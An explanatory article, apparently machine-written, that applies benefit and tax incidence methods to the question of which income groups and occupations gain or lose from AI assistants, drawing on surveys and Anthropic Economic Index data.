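# Measuring whom AI assistants serve, by income and occupation

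## What incidence analysis asks, and how it applies to AI assistants

Incidence analysis is the part of public economics that studies who ends up with the benefit of a public programme or the burden of a tax. The people who use a service or send in a tax payment are often not the ones who gain or lose, and economists have methods for telling the two groups apart. They can apply the same methods to AI assistants, which are general-purpose systems built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. People and firms use these assistants for tasks through chat, office software or agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). The aim is to find how the gains and losses are distributed across rich and poor households and across occupations.

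### Benefit incidence: who uses a public service

Public services are often free or rationed, so their prices do not show what they are worth to users. In 1970, Henry Aaron and Martin McGuire argued that economists should value such a service at what each user would be willing to pay for it. This is right in theory, but the valuations proved very hard to estimate. In 1979, Jacob Meerman, working on Malaysia, and Marcelo Selowsky, working on Colombia, used a cruder method, combining government spending on a service with data on who used it. Their approach became standard in developing countries, and *Benefit incidence* (Demery, 2000) is the World Bank's practical guide to it.

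The analyst first divides public spending on a service by the number of users, which gives a subsidy per user. A household survey then shows who the users are, and the analyst credits each of them with that subsidy. Finally the analyst ranks the population by income or household spending, cuts it into equal groups and adds up what each group received. For a service with several levels, such as schooling, a group's share of the total is

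share of group *j* = Σ (group *j*'s share of users at level *i* × level *i*'s share of spending),

summed over all the levels. Demery's figures for education in Indonesia in 1989 show the formula at work.

| Level of schooling | Share of spending | Share going to poorest fifth | Share going to richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 62% | 22% | 14% |
| Junior secondary | 17% | 7% | 34% |
| Senior secondary | 12% | 3% | 56% |
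| University and other tertiary | 9% | 0% | 92% |
| All levels | 100% | 15% | 29% |

For the poorest fifth, the sum is 0.62 × 22 + 0.17 × 7 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.09 × 0, or about 15 percent. The richest fifth got nearly twice as much, mostly because its children stayed in school longer. But the subsidy equalled 12 percent of household spending in the poorest fifth and only 5 percent in the richest. A claim that AI "favours the rich" therefore needs to specify whether they benefit more in absolute terms or relative to what they have.

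Demery acknowledged that cost per user doesn't measure how much users value a service, and that the method leaves out how people respond to it. For example, a family that would otherwise have paid for a private school gains something different from one that would have kept the child at home.

### Tax incidence: why the first recipient may not keep the gain

Tax economists start by distinguishing who legally pays a tax from who is poorer because of it. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, give the American payroll tax as their example. The law splits it equally between employer and employee, but the standard view is that employees bear all of it, because employers make up for their half by paying lower wages.

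How the burden divides depends, in the textbook model, on how easily each side of the market can walk away. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1 percent. If the government puts a small tax on a good, the price that sellers keep changes, per dollar of tax, by

ε_D / (ε_S − ε_D),

where ε_D is the elasticity of demand (a negative number) and ε_S the elasticity of supply. Suppose ε_D is −1 and ε_S is 3. The formula gives −1/4: sellers lose 25 cents of each dollar of tax and buyers pay the other 75. Buyers bear more because they are the less flexible side.

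A tax in one market can also affect others. Harberger (1962), in *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax*, modelled a tax on corporate capital in an economy with two industries and two inputs, capital and labour. Investors move money from taxed corporations to untaxed businesses, which lowers returns there too. Harberger concluded that owners of capital probably bear about the whole tax, including those who own no corporate shares. But this conclusion depends on the elasticities. Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, points out that with other values, workers in the same model can bear anything from a negative share of the tax to more than 100 percent of it.

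The closest precedent for a cost-saving technology may be a tax cut for French restaurants. In July 2009 France lowered value-added tax on sit-down meals from 19.6 to 5.5 percent. Restaurant owners, who collect the tax, got the money first, and the government had persuaded their trade associations to sign a non-binding agreement to use it for lower prices, jobs and investment. In *Who Really Benefits from Consumption Tax Cuts?*, Benzarti and Carloni compared restaurants with other service firms before and after the cut. They estimated that thirty months later, owners still had 55.7 percent of the money, while employees had 18.6 percent, customers 13.6 percent, and suppliers of food and other materials 12.1 percent.

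An AI assistant that lowers a firm's costs puts the firm's owners in a similar position. But the tax cut reached every sit-down restaurant on the same day, while firms adopt AI at different times. A firm whose rivals have not yet adopted it has even less reason to lower its prices.

The French result fits a wider pattern. Benzarti's review of two decades of evidence found that firms tend to keep much of a cut in value-added tax but pass increases on to customers, which the textbook formula does not predict. Employers also often bear their own part of payroll taxes, perhaps because paying equally productive colleagues different wages would seem unfair. Who receives a tax change first can therefore affect who ends up with the gain or loss. For AI, this means researchers cannot calculate who will keep the gains from two elasticities alone. They have to measure who receives the gains first and,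 separately, where those gains go.

*First-round incidence* is who receives a gain before wages, prices and profits adjust, and *economic incidence* is who holds the gain or loss afterward. Much of the difference between the two comes from pass-through, the fraction of a productivity gain that shows up in pay or in lower prices.

### What changes when the service is a private AI product

An analyst can divide a ministry of education's budget by the number of pupils, but there is no equivalent figure for ChatGPT. The developer's computing costs are a poor substitute, because a limerick may take as much computing as a letter that gets a tenant's deposit back. Prices are only slightly more helpful. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported OpenAI figures showing about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying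 subscribers in early December 2026, or about one paying subscriber for every twelve weekly users. The paid total includes business subscriptions, which the user usually doesn't pay for.

The analyst therefore has to estimate the gain itself, which introduces most of the error. One approach is to estimate the time a task takes with and without AI and value the difference at the worker's wage. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, did this for conversations with Claude sampled between January 2025 and February 2026. Modifying existing software, for example, took an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. Both times are Claude's own estimates rather than measurements.

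Benefit incidence studies rely on household surveys because a school's records contain the number of pupils but not their parents' incomes. An AI company's logs also lack users' incomes, and they may leave out whole groups of users. OpenAI's usage data for the first quarter of 2026 cover only consumer plans. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the data exclude enterprise and education products and so understate use at work and in education. If employers mostly buy access for office staff, the missing users are better paid than average, and the logs make use look more equal than it is.

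The largest difference is that an AI assistant can harm people who never use it. In a study of school subsidies, the lowest possible benefit is zero, for a child who is not enrolled, but with AI a non-user's benefit can be negative. *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (Manning, 2024) cites Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, which reported that its AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents about a year after the company had laid off 700 employees. Because the layoffs came first, the case does not prove that AI cost those people their jobs. It does show that a count of users would miss an agent whom an employer replaces with AI.

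### Three meanings of "served"

To say that an AI assistant serves someone can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Reached:** the person uses the tool. Surveys and usage logs can establish this.
- **Helped:** the tool lets the person do something faster, better or at all. Showing this takes a comparison with how the same person, or a similar one, would have managed without it.
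- **Better off in the end:** once pay, prices, jobs and profits have adjusted, the person's household has more money, time or useful services than it would have had if AI assistants did not exist.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large American software company that introduced an AI tool for its customer support agents in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Access to the tool raised the agents' productivity by 14 percent on average, and novices gained much more. The tool reached these agents and helped them, but whether it left them better off depends on whether their pay rose and on how many of them the company goes on employing. Manning argued that as AI takes over routine enquiries, the less skilled agents, who gained most from the early tool, could be the most likely to lose their jobs.

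People can also benefit from AI assistants without using them. A pensioner who has never opened a chatbot may be better off because a fund she holds owns shares in a chipmaker, or because her accountant now charges less.

Manning also warned against inferring effects on the whole economy from effects within one job. When novices gain more than experts in the same job, pay gaps within that job may narrow, but gaps across the economy can still widen if the jobs that gain are mostly well paid.

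### The accounting of gains and losses

In their handbook chapter Fullerton and Metcalf, in *Tax incidence*, divide the burden of a tax among consumers, who pay higher prices, workers, who earn lower wages, and the owners of capital and other inputs, who earn lower returns. Gains from AI travel through the same channels in the opposite direction. For any household, the account is:

net gain = what its members keep as users + what they save as customers + their share of employers' extra profits + their share of AI companies' profits − what they lose in jobs, hours and pay.

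The sum includes employers and AI companies only because people own them. A company's profit has to end up with some household, through shares, a pension fund or a family business.

A hypothetical design firm gains $1,000 a month from an AI assistant. The firm earns $600 of this from extra work its staff now have time for, and saves the other $400 by no longer paying a freelance illustrator. It spends $100 on subscriptions, pays its staff $200 more and cuts its prices by $150 in total. Its owner keeps the remaining $550. Of the $100 in subscriptions, $60 goes to computing and $40 to the AI company's shareholders.

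| Who | Monthly change |
|---|---|
| The firm's staff, as users | +$200 |
| The firm's customers | +$150 |
| The firm's owner | +$550 |
| The AI company's shareholders | +$40 |
| The freelance illustrator | −$400 |
| **Net gain** | **+$540** |

An analyst who looked only at the firm's books would report a gain of $1,000. But $400 of that is a transfer from the illustrator, and it stays a pure transfer until she finds other work. The analyst could also count part of the gain twice by crediting the staff with the full $600 of saved time and then adding the owner's profit.

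### Ranking the people

An analyst has to rank people to say whether gains go to the rich or the poor, and different rankings can give opposite answers. The three usual rankings are by a person's own wage, by the average wage in the person's occupation, and by household income adjusted for household size.

A hypothetical part-time receptionist earns $18,000 a year and has no children with her spouse, a surgeon who earns $400,000. A software tester earns $90,000 and supports a partner and three children. The receptionist ranks near the bottom by own wage, well below the tester, and ranking by occupation gives the same order. A common way to adjust for household size is to divide household income by the square root of the number of members. This gives about $296,000 for the receptionist's household and $40,000 for the tester's. An hour that AI saves the receptionist therefore counts as a gain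 to a low-paid worker when people are ranked by wage or occupation, but as a gain to a rich household when they are ranked by adjusted household income.

Household income is the best guide to living standards, and it is the only one of the three that covers students, pensioners and the unemployed, who have no wage to rank. Selden and Wasylenko (1992), in *Benefit incidence analysis in developing countries*, recommended grouping households into tenths, or deciles, and adjusting each household's income for who lives in it. Most AI studies cannot do this, because usage logs contain no incomes. Fan and Nguyen rank occupations by average wage, so their results describe jobs and do not show whether the gains go to the workers or their employers.

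Two details of ranking can distort a result without anyone noticing. One is whether the groups contain equal numbers of people or of households. Demery's figures for Colombia, from 1992, give the poorest fifth 23 percent of education spending, compared with 15 percent in Indonesia. But the Colombian analysts ranked households, and since poor households tend to be larger, their poorest fifth contained more than a fifth of the people. The other detail is when people are ranked. Benefit incidence studies rank people by their position before they receive the benefit. If an analyst ranks people after some have lost their jobs to AI, a laid-off copywriter who had a middle income is counted in the bottom decile, and the loss is wrongly attributed to the poor.

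Studies that rank by occupation depend on three official systems. O*NET is a United States government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the federal scheme for sorting American jobs, and its broadest level has 22 civilian groups. The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), the International Labour Organization's counterpart for comparing countries, has nine broad civilian groups.

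Fan and Nguyen matched each conversation to an O*NET task, each task to a SOC group, and each SOC group to an ISCO group. SOC, the American scheme, puts IT support staff and laboratory technicians in the same broad groups as engineers and scientists, and all of these become "professionals" in ISCO. The ISCO group for technicians, about 17 percent of employment, is therefore assigned no AI use, and the gains look somewhat more concentrated at the top than they are.

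## Counting users by income

The first step in working out whom AI assistants serve is to count their users by income. AI companies' logs don't include users' incomes, so researchers rely mostly on surveys that record both use and income.

From such a survey they can calculate a group's *representation ratio*, which is its share of users divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means that the group has as many users as its size would suggest. The same number also compares rates of use:

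representation ratio = group's share of users ÷ group's share of population = group's rate of use ÷ everyone's rate of use.

If 30 percent of all adults use a product and a group's ratio is 1.2, then 36 percent of that group uses it. The highest possible ratio depends on the group's size. If every user were in the richer half of the population, that half's ratio would be 2, the highest it can be, while the ratio for the richest tenth could reach 10. A ratio of 1.6 is therefore very high for the richer half but modest for the richest tenth.

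### What counts as use

The adoption rate measured in the same group of people can vary widely depending on the question. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. More than half had tried ChatGPT, and 41 percent had used it for work. In the previous two weeks, 29 percent had done so, and 16 percent had used it for a core task of their job.

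Counting everyone who has ever used AI gives equal weight to someone who asked one question in 2023 and someone who works with an assistant all day. Focaldata (2026), a research company that runs a monthly survey of British and American workers with the Financial Times, found that 65 percent had used AI in their job at least once but fewer than one in five used it daily. The share of daily users, however, understates how many people use AI on a given day. The Financial Times estimated from the same poll, in *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, that about a quarter of British workers and almost a third of American workers use AI on any given workday. This figure is higher because someone who uses AI only on Mondays and Thursdays isn't a daily user but is counted on those two days.

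Another choice is whether to count AI use only at work or anywhere. A work-only survey leaves out everyone without a job and misses much of what employed people do with AI. *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, found that half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it mainly for personal tasks, while the other half used it at least as much for work. Since well-paid jobs tend to involve more writing and analysis, counting only use at work probably makes the income gap look wider.

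A survey can also count people or households. In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), 57 percent reported some use. The share was 40.2 percent in households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7 percent in those with $150,000 or more.

Part of this gap arises because the Census question asks about AI use by household. Suppose every adult has a 40 percent chance of using AI, regardless of whether others at home use it. A one-person household then has a 40 percent chance of including a user, while a couple has a 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 percent, chance. Couples tend to have higher household incomes because many have two earners. The question would therefore show an income gap even if rich and poor individuals used AI at the same rate.

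Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed the individual records from this survey. They had 7,209 adults after dropping incomplete records, and their percentages differ slightly from USAFacts' figures.

| Household income | Share reporting AI use in the household |
|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 39.2% |
| $25,000–$34,999 | 42.9% |
| $35,000–$49,999 | 44.9% |
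| $50,000–$74,999 | 56.7% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 59.2% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 66.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 76.3% |

When Ford and Ford compared people of similar age, education, sex, race, place of residence and telework status, the gap in AI use between the top and bottom income bands shrank from 37 percentage points to 21. An incidence analyst needs the 37-point figure because the aim is to find who benefits, whatever the reason. The 21-point figure is more useful for studying whether income itself keeps people from using AI. Ford and Ford concluded that the divide is a problem of skills rather than affordability, but a 21-point gap between people with similar education suggests that skills don't fully explain it.

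Among households that used AI, the number of purposes they used it for varied little with income, though the top income band reported about 15 percent more than the bottom. But the number of purposes doesn't measure how much a household uses AI, since one purpose can take a minute a month or four hours a day. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the time workers say they save with AI rises steeply with income.

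### Who answers, and whether the answers are true

The best surveys choose their respondents at random. For its KnowledgePanel, the polling company Ipsos starts from a sample of home addresses and invites the people who live there. In an opt-in survey, people volunteer, often through a website. They probably spend more time online than average and so are more likely to use AI.

Two polls by Epoch AI show how much results can vary with the sample. In *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from late 2025, 60 percent of respondents (3,382 of 5,660) had used AI in the past week. In the March 2026 poll, which used the Ipsos panel, only about half of respondents had, although AI use was growing. The comparison is rough because the 60 percent is unweighted and the online survey aimed to represent registered voters rather than all adults.

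Weighting corrects some of the imbalance between respondents and the population. Pollsters give each respondent *i* a weight *w*, which is larger for people from groups that rarely answer, and calculate

share of users = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *y* is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user. In the Census data, 63.3 percent of respondents reported household use before weighting and 57.1 percent after it. Weighting has a cost in precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If 50 people have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of 3, the 100 respondents are worth only 80.

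Weights can't correct false answers, and some respondents tick boxes carelessly. *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, Epoch AI's questionnaire for the 2025 survey, therefore includes an invented product, "Clarity by Axiom AI", in its list of AI services. When Ipsos (2026) asked about "Clarity AI" in March, fewer than 0.5 percent of adults said they had used it.

A few careless respondents can still distort the figures for a small service. Ipsos found that 3 percent of adults had used Claude in the past week, or roughly 60 of its 2,021 respondents. Epoch AI dropped 25 people from that wave because they reported using or subscribing to Clarity AI, a fake product. If all 25 had also ticked Claude, they would have made up a large part of its apparent users. The check also misses most people who tick a single box at random, since only one in ten of them would pick the fake product from a list of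 ten.

Other respondents make honest mistakes, because Google, Microsoft and Meta have added assistants to products people already used, and a person may not know whether a summary above search results counts. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a follow-up question to people who selected these services about how they had accessed them.

### The income mix of six AI services

The most detailed income figures come from three waves of the Ipsos survey, on March 3–5, March 13–15 and April 3–5, 2026. Epoch AI pooled the answers of 5,069 respondents, excluded 43 of them who had reported using the survey's fictitious product, and took household incomes from the panel's profile data. For comparison, it used Census figures, in which 50 percent of US adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more and 24 percent in households with less than $50,000.

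Of ChatGPT's weekly users, 60.3 percent lived in households with $100,000 or more, so that group's representation ratio is 60.3 / 50, or 1.21. Another 17.2 percent lived in households with less than $50,000, which gives 17.2 / 24, or 0.72. The same calculation for all six services gives these ratios:

| Service | Weekly users in sample | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
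| Claude | 201 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.27 |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| Grok | 221 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Meta AI | 359 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 0.73 |

Multiplying each ratio by the service's overall rate of use gives the rate in each group. In the first wave, 31 percent of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, which implies about 37 percent of adults in the upper group and 22 percent in the lower. For Claude, the rates are about 5 percent and just under 1 percent. For Meta AI, they are about 6 percent and 11 percent, so poorer adults use it more. One likely reason is that Meta AI is free and is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which many people already have on their phones.

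An estimate based on one company's users can therefore be badly wrong for AI as a whole. Suppose every weekly user gains $10 a week. The richer half of adults would receive 80 percent of the gain based on Claude's users and 60 percent based on ChatGPT's, but only 37 percent based on Meta AI's, which would make AI seem to favour the poorer half.

Fan and Nguyen's estimates of time saved have this weakness because they are based on conversations with Claude. An analyst can't correct it by giving more weight to Claude's poorer users, because the logs don't show which users those are. The pooled survey includes only about 13 Claude users from households under $50,000, too few to represent tens of millions of adults.

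Small samples also make the ratios themselves less precise. Epoch AI published 90 percent confidence intervals, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about nine in ten such intervals would contain the true figure. For the upper group, Claude's interval runs from 1.50 to 1.69 and ChatGPT's from 1.16 to 1.25, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Meta AI's runs from 0.65 to 0.81, well below 1. But Grok's, from 1.01 to 1.24, overlaps with those of both ChatGPT and Gemini, so the survey can't show which of the three has the richest users.

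The estimate for Claude's poorer users is 0.27, with a range of roughly 0.15 to 0.4 based on a simple calculation from the sample size. These users are clearly under-represented, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

The intervals don't cover errors in the population shares. Epoch AI took these shares from 2024 data, and incomes have probably risen since. It also left out householders' children to approximate the adult population, which may have excluded adults living with their parents. If the true share of adults in households with $100,000 or more was 53 percent in early 2026, the upper group's ratio would fall from 1.21 to 1.14 for ChatGPT and from 1.60 to 1.51 for Claude. The services' ranking would stay the same because the same correction applies to all of them.

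### Pay and use at work

Surveys of workers usually ask about personal pay rather than household income. The largest gap appears in the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*, where more than 60 percent of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners. The figures come from the first wave of the Focaldata poll, which covered 2,365 people in Britain and 1,754 in the United States between February 26 and March 9, 2026.

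The best-paid group must be small, because Focaldata found that fewer than 20 percent of all workers use AI daily. If 60 percent of the best-paid use it daily, and everyone else does so at the lower earners' rate of 16 percent, the best-paid can be at most about 9 percent of workers. If middle earners are more likely than lower earners to use AI daily, the group is even smaller. The poll therefore compares a small group of top earners with lower earners, while Epoch AI's upper group is half of all adults.

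Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a survey of more than 17,000 US workers, also found a gap, though by job quality rather than income. Gallup's definition of a "quality job" covers pay and benefits, safety, opportunities for growth, a say in decisions and a workable schedule. Of employees who use AI at least weekly, 52 percent have such a job, compared with 32 percent of those who never use it. Since 41 percent of all workers have quality jobs, the representation ratio of people in these jobs among weekly users is about 1.27. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported from the same study that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly. Together, these figures imply that about 36 percent of people in quality jobs and 23 percent of everyone else use AI at least weekly.

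Gallup's definition of a good job may create part of that gap. It includes influence over the introduction of technology, and people with that influence may get access to AI more easily.

The Danish study can separate pay from occupation because Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official earnings records. They used earnings from 2022, so any later effect of ChatGPT on pay couldn't distort the comparison. Within the same occupation, people who had used ChatGPT for work already earned slightly more than those who hadn't. On average, 40 percent of workers had used it, and a worker who earned twice as much as another in the same occupation was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have done so.

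The gap rises to nearly 6 points among workers of the same age, experience, sex and wealth. Younger workers use ChatGPT more and earn less, so the simple comparison hides much of the link between pay and use. As with the Census data, the smaller, unadjusted figure is the right one for an incidence analysis.

The difference between men and women was much larger. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely when the researchers compared people in the same workplace who had similar tasks and other characteristics. Because women earn less on average, this difference widens the gap in use by personal pay. It has less effect on the gap by household income, since many women share a household with a man.

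Use for work varied even more between occupations, from 12 percent of financial advisors to 65 percent of marketing professionals. Similarly, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that junior lawyers, accountants and software developers used AI about as much as their senior colleagues, and that both groups used it much more than people in lower-paid occupations in the same industries. Most of the gap in use between higher and lower earners therefore seems to come from the kinds of jobs they have.

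### Why levels differ when the direction doesn't

Surveys of the same country can give very different totals. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* puts use at work at 32 percent, while Google's *Unlocking Britain’s next era of productivity* puts it at 73 percent in 2026. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Google reports that use doubled in a year. But Google, which sells AI products, also classes only 10 percent of the workforce as not yet experimenting with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 27 percent who, by its own total, don't use it.

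The word "AI" is also ambiguous in surveys, because people can reasonably count film recommendations or a phone's voice assistant as AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 57 percent of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33 percent had ever used an AI chatbot.

A loose definition of "user" raises the figures for rich and poor alike, so it affects the measured level of use more than the ranking of income groups. An error could reverse that ranking only if it were much larger in one income group than in the other. Some errors do differ by income, but not all in the same direction. Asking about whole households probably exaggerates the gap, while surveying online volunteers probably understates it, because the sample misses poor people who are rarely online. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (June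 2026), based on an Ipsos survey of 1,533 people in the workforce, again found a gap in the same direction. Half of workers who earned less than $50,000 and had no college degree never used AI at work, compared with a fifth of college graduates.

The direction of the income gap is therefore well established for AI use as a whole in the United States, although it reverses for one product, Meta AI. The size of the gap is much less certain.

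### Whether the gap is closing

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, told the Financial Times that personal computers also spread unequally at first and that the gap closed as they became common. He would worry more if the gap in AI use took a decade or two to close.

Whether a gap is closing can depend on the measure. Suppose use rises from 60 to 90 percent among the rich and from 30 to 60 percent among the poor. The gap stays at 30 percentage points. The ratio of the rich usage rate to the poor one falls from 2 to 1.5, which suggests the gap is narrowing, while the ratio of the poor non-usage rate to the rich one rises from 1.75 to 4, which suggests it is widening. And once nearly everyone has tried AI, the gap in "ever used" has to close, even if the gap in daily use is growing.

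The income figures above don't yet show a trend. Epoch AI found no significant change in any service's income mix across its three survey waves, but the waves covered only a month. The Danish results date from ChatGPT's first year or so, and Humlum told PsyPost that the inequalities could narrow or widen. In Denmark, the enthusiasm of younger, lower-paid workers offset much of the earnings gap, but the Financial Times found in 2026 that the heaviest users at work were people in their thirties with longer tenures. This suggests that the gap could widen, because young workers may no longer offset as much of it, though the two surveys cover different countries and occupations.

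Epoch AI began a monthly survey in October 2026 that should eventually give a clearer answer, because it will repeat the same core questions. But several questions differ from those in the March survey, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). A change in use between March and October could partly reflect the new wording.

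## Measuring use by occupation

Jobs seem to account for most of the income gap in AI use, so it helps to measure use by occupation, using three kinds of evidence. An *exposure score* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies' records show what people asked an assistant to do, but not their occupations. Workers can report both in surveys, but they may not notice or remember all their use.

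### Exposure scores

Researchers build an exposure score by breaking each occupation into activities and judging which of them AI could help with. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, uses a score based on 41 work activities in O*NET. The score's creators rated how likely AI tools were to aid or replace each activity, then ranked occupations by how much the highly rated activities matter to the job. Kneebone and Holmes classed the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed.

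In census data for 2023, 30.6 million workers held highly exposed jobs. Of these workers, 20 percent lived in lower-income households (those with less than 80 percent of the local median income), compared with 28 percent of all workers. Lower-income workers therefore have a representation ratio of about 0.71 among highly exposed workers. Half of the lower-income workers in highly exposed jobs did office and administrative work, such as reception or secretarial work, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers.

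A score like this doesn't distinguish jobs that AI may make easier from jobs it may eliminate. It also depends on the raters' judgement. In 2023 the Pew Research Center rated operating vehicles and machinery as highly exposed, but *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) found no Claude conversations matched to that activity in data from early 2025.

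In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at it. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that were exposed, and published three versions of the scores, each assuming more capable AI than the last.

### From a conversation to an occupation

The most detailed company records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original five-step method.

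1. Anthropic draws a sample. The first contained a million conversations from free and Pro accounts between December 16 and 23, 2024, and left out business customers.
2. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers whether it possibly involves an occupational task. If the answer is no, the conversation drops out.
3. Claude matches the conversation to one O*NET task. The database has almost 20,000 tasks, too many to give the model at once, so Anthropic sorted them into 12 broad groups and 474 narrower ones. Claude picks a broad group, then a narrower group within it, then a task.
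4. Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise.
5. Anthropic credits each task's conversations to the occupations that list the task. If several do, it divides the conversations equally among them.

Suppose a shop worker asks Claude for code that puts the staff rota on a web page. Claude matches the request to a programming task. If 3,000 conversations match that task and three occupations list it, each occupation gets 1,000. All three are software jobs, and none of the five steps records that the request came from a shop worker. An analyst might then value the conversation at a software developer's wage, which averages $72 an hour in Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's data, and so count a low-paid worker's gain as a high-paid worker's.

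The last two steps add smaller errors. Because of the cut-off, a task that appears unused may have had 14 conversations. Equal division ignores the size of occupations, so an occupation with a million workers is assigned no more of a shared task's use than one with ten thousand.

Human raters checked 150 conversations and found the chosen task acceptable in 86 percent of them, which suggests that the third step works fairly well. But the raters judged only whether the task fitted the conversation, not whether it fitted the user's job.

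Claude also labels how each person worked with it. Anthropic calls it automation if the user hands over a whole task or only passes error messages back until the result works, and augmentation if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work. In the first sample, 43 percent of conversations were automation and 57 percent augmentation. The labels don't show who gains. An employee who hands over a whole report may go home early, or may lose the job because the employer no longer needs them.

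### What the records mix together

Much of what people do with Claude isn't paid work. In *Learning curves*, its March report, Anthropic (2026) classified 35 percent of chat conversations from November 2025 as personal and 19 percent as coursework. By February 2026, the shares were 42 and 12 percent, so more than half of the conversations in both months were not for work. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the personal share was around 35 percent on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends.

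A conversation counts towards an occupation if it resembles one of that occupation's tasks, even if the user doesn't work in that occupation. Someone planning their own meals can be counted as a dietitian. In Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's data, 20 percent of Claude conversations counted towards college teachers, who earn $51 an hour on average. Many of these conversations probably came from students.

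Personal use can also create the false impression that lower-paid workers are catching up in their use of AI. The March report found that Claude use had "broadened to lower-wage tasks", as the average wage attached to a chat task fell from $49.30 an hour in November to $47.90 in February. Anthropic attributed the fall mostly to an increase in simple questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, and to programmers moving their work from chat to other Claude products.

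The June report allows a rare check on the method because Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' Claude usage to a survey that asked for their occupations. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but only 4 percent of Claude sessions matched management tasks. The survey isn't representative even of Claude's users, so some of this gap may come from who answered. Still, the gap fits Anthropic's explanation that managers mostly use Claude for things other than managing, and it may also explain why Handa and colleagues found little use in the best-paid occupations.

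Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) compares this traffic with chat. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 46 percent of interface traffic and 34 percent of chat. Office and administrative tasks had risen to 13 percent of interface traffic. Automation dominated interface traffic, while 45 percent of chat conversations were automation and 52 percent were augmentation. When a company's software sends Claude a thousand invoices overnight, there may be no individual user to assign to an occupation, and the company is the first to benefit.

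The number of records is also a poor measure of the amount of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, which the March report counted as separate tasks.

Finally, Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of chat conversations in February 2026, while the corresponding occupations have about 4 percent of US jobs, a ratio of nearly 9. If 45 percent of all workers use AI, a ratio based on people can't exceed 1 / 0.45, or 2.2, even for an occupation in which everybody uses it. Some of the excess is real, because programmers use Claude heavily, but some comes from students, hobbyists and people like the shop worker.

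Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells Claude and would benefit from evidence that Claude does valuable work and helps people more than it replaces them. Others can reanalyse the summary data it publishes, as Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns did, but they can't check how Claude labelled the underlying private conversations.

### What workers report

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, an August working paper, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers instead of analyzing conversations. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026, and their occupation data cover 13,920 employed people. Each person typed in a job title, saw the ten most important O*NET tasks for that occupation, and ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average. AI users then ticked which of those tasks AI regularly helped with.

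In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four waves, use ranged from 5.3 percent of animal caretakers to 87.3 percent of computer and information research scientists. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Weighted by size, more than 80 percent of occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but about 60 percent had rates below 50 percent.

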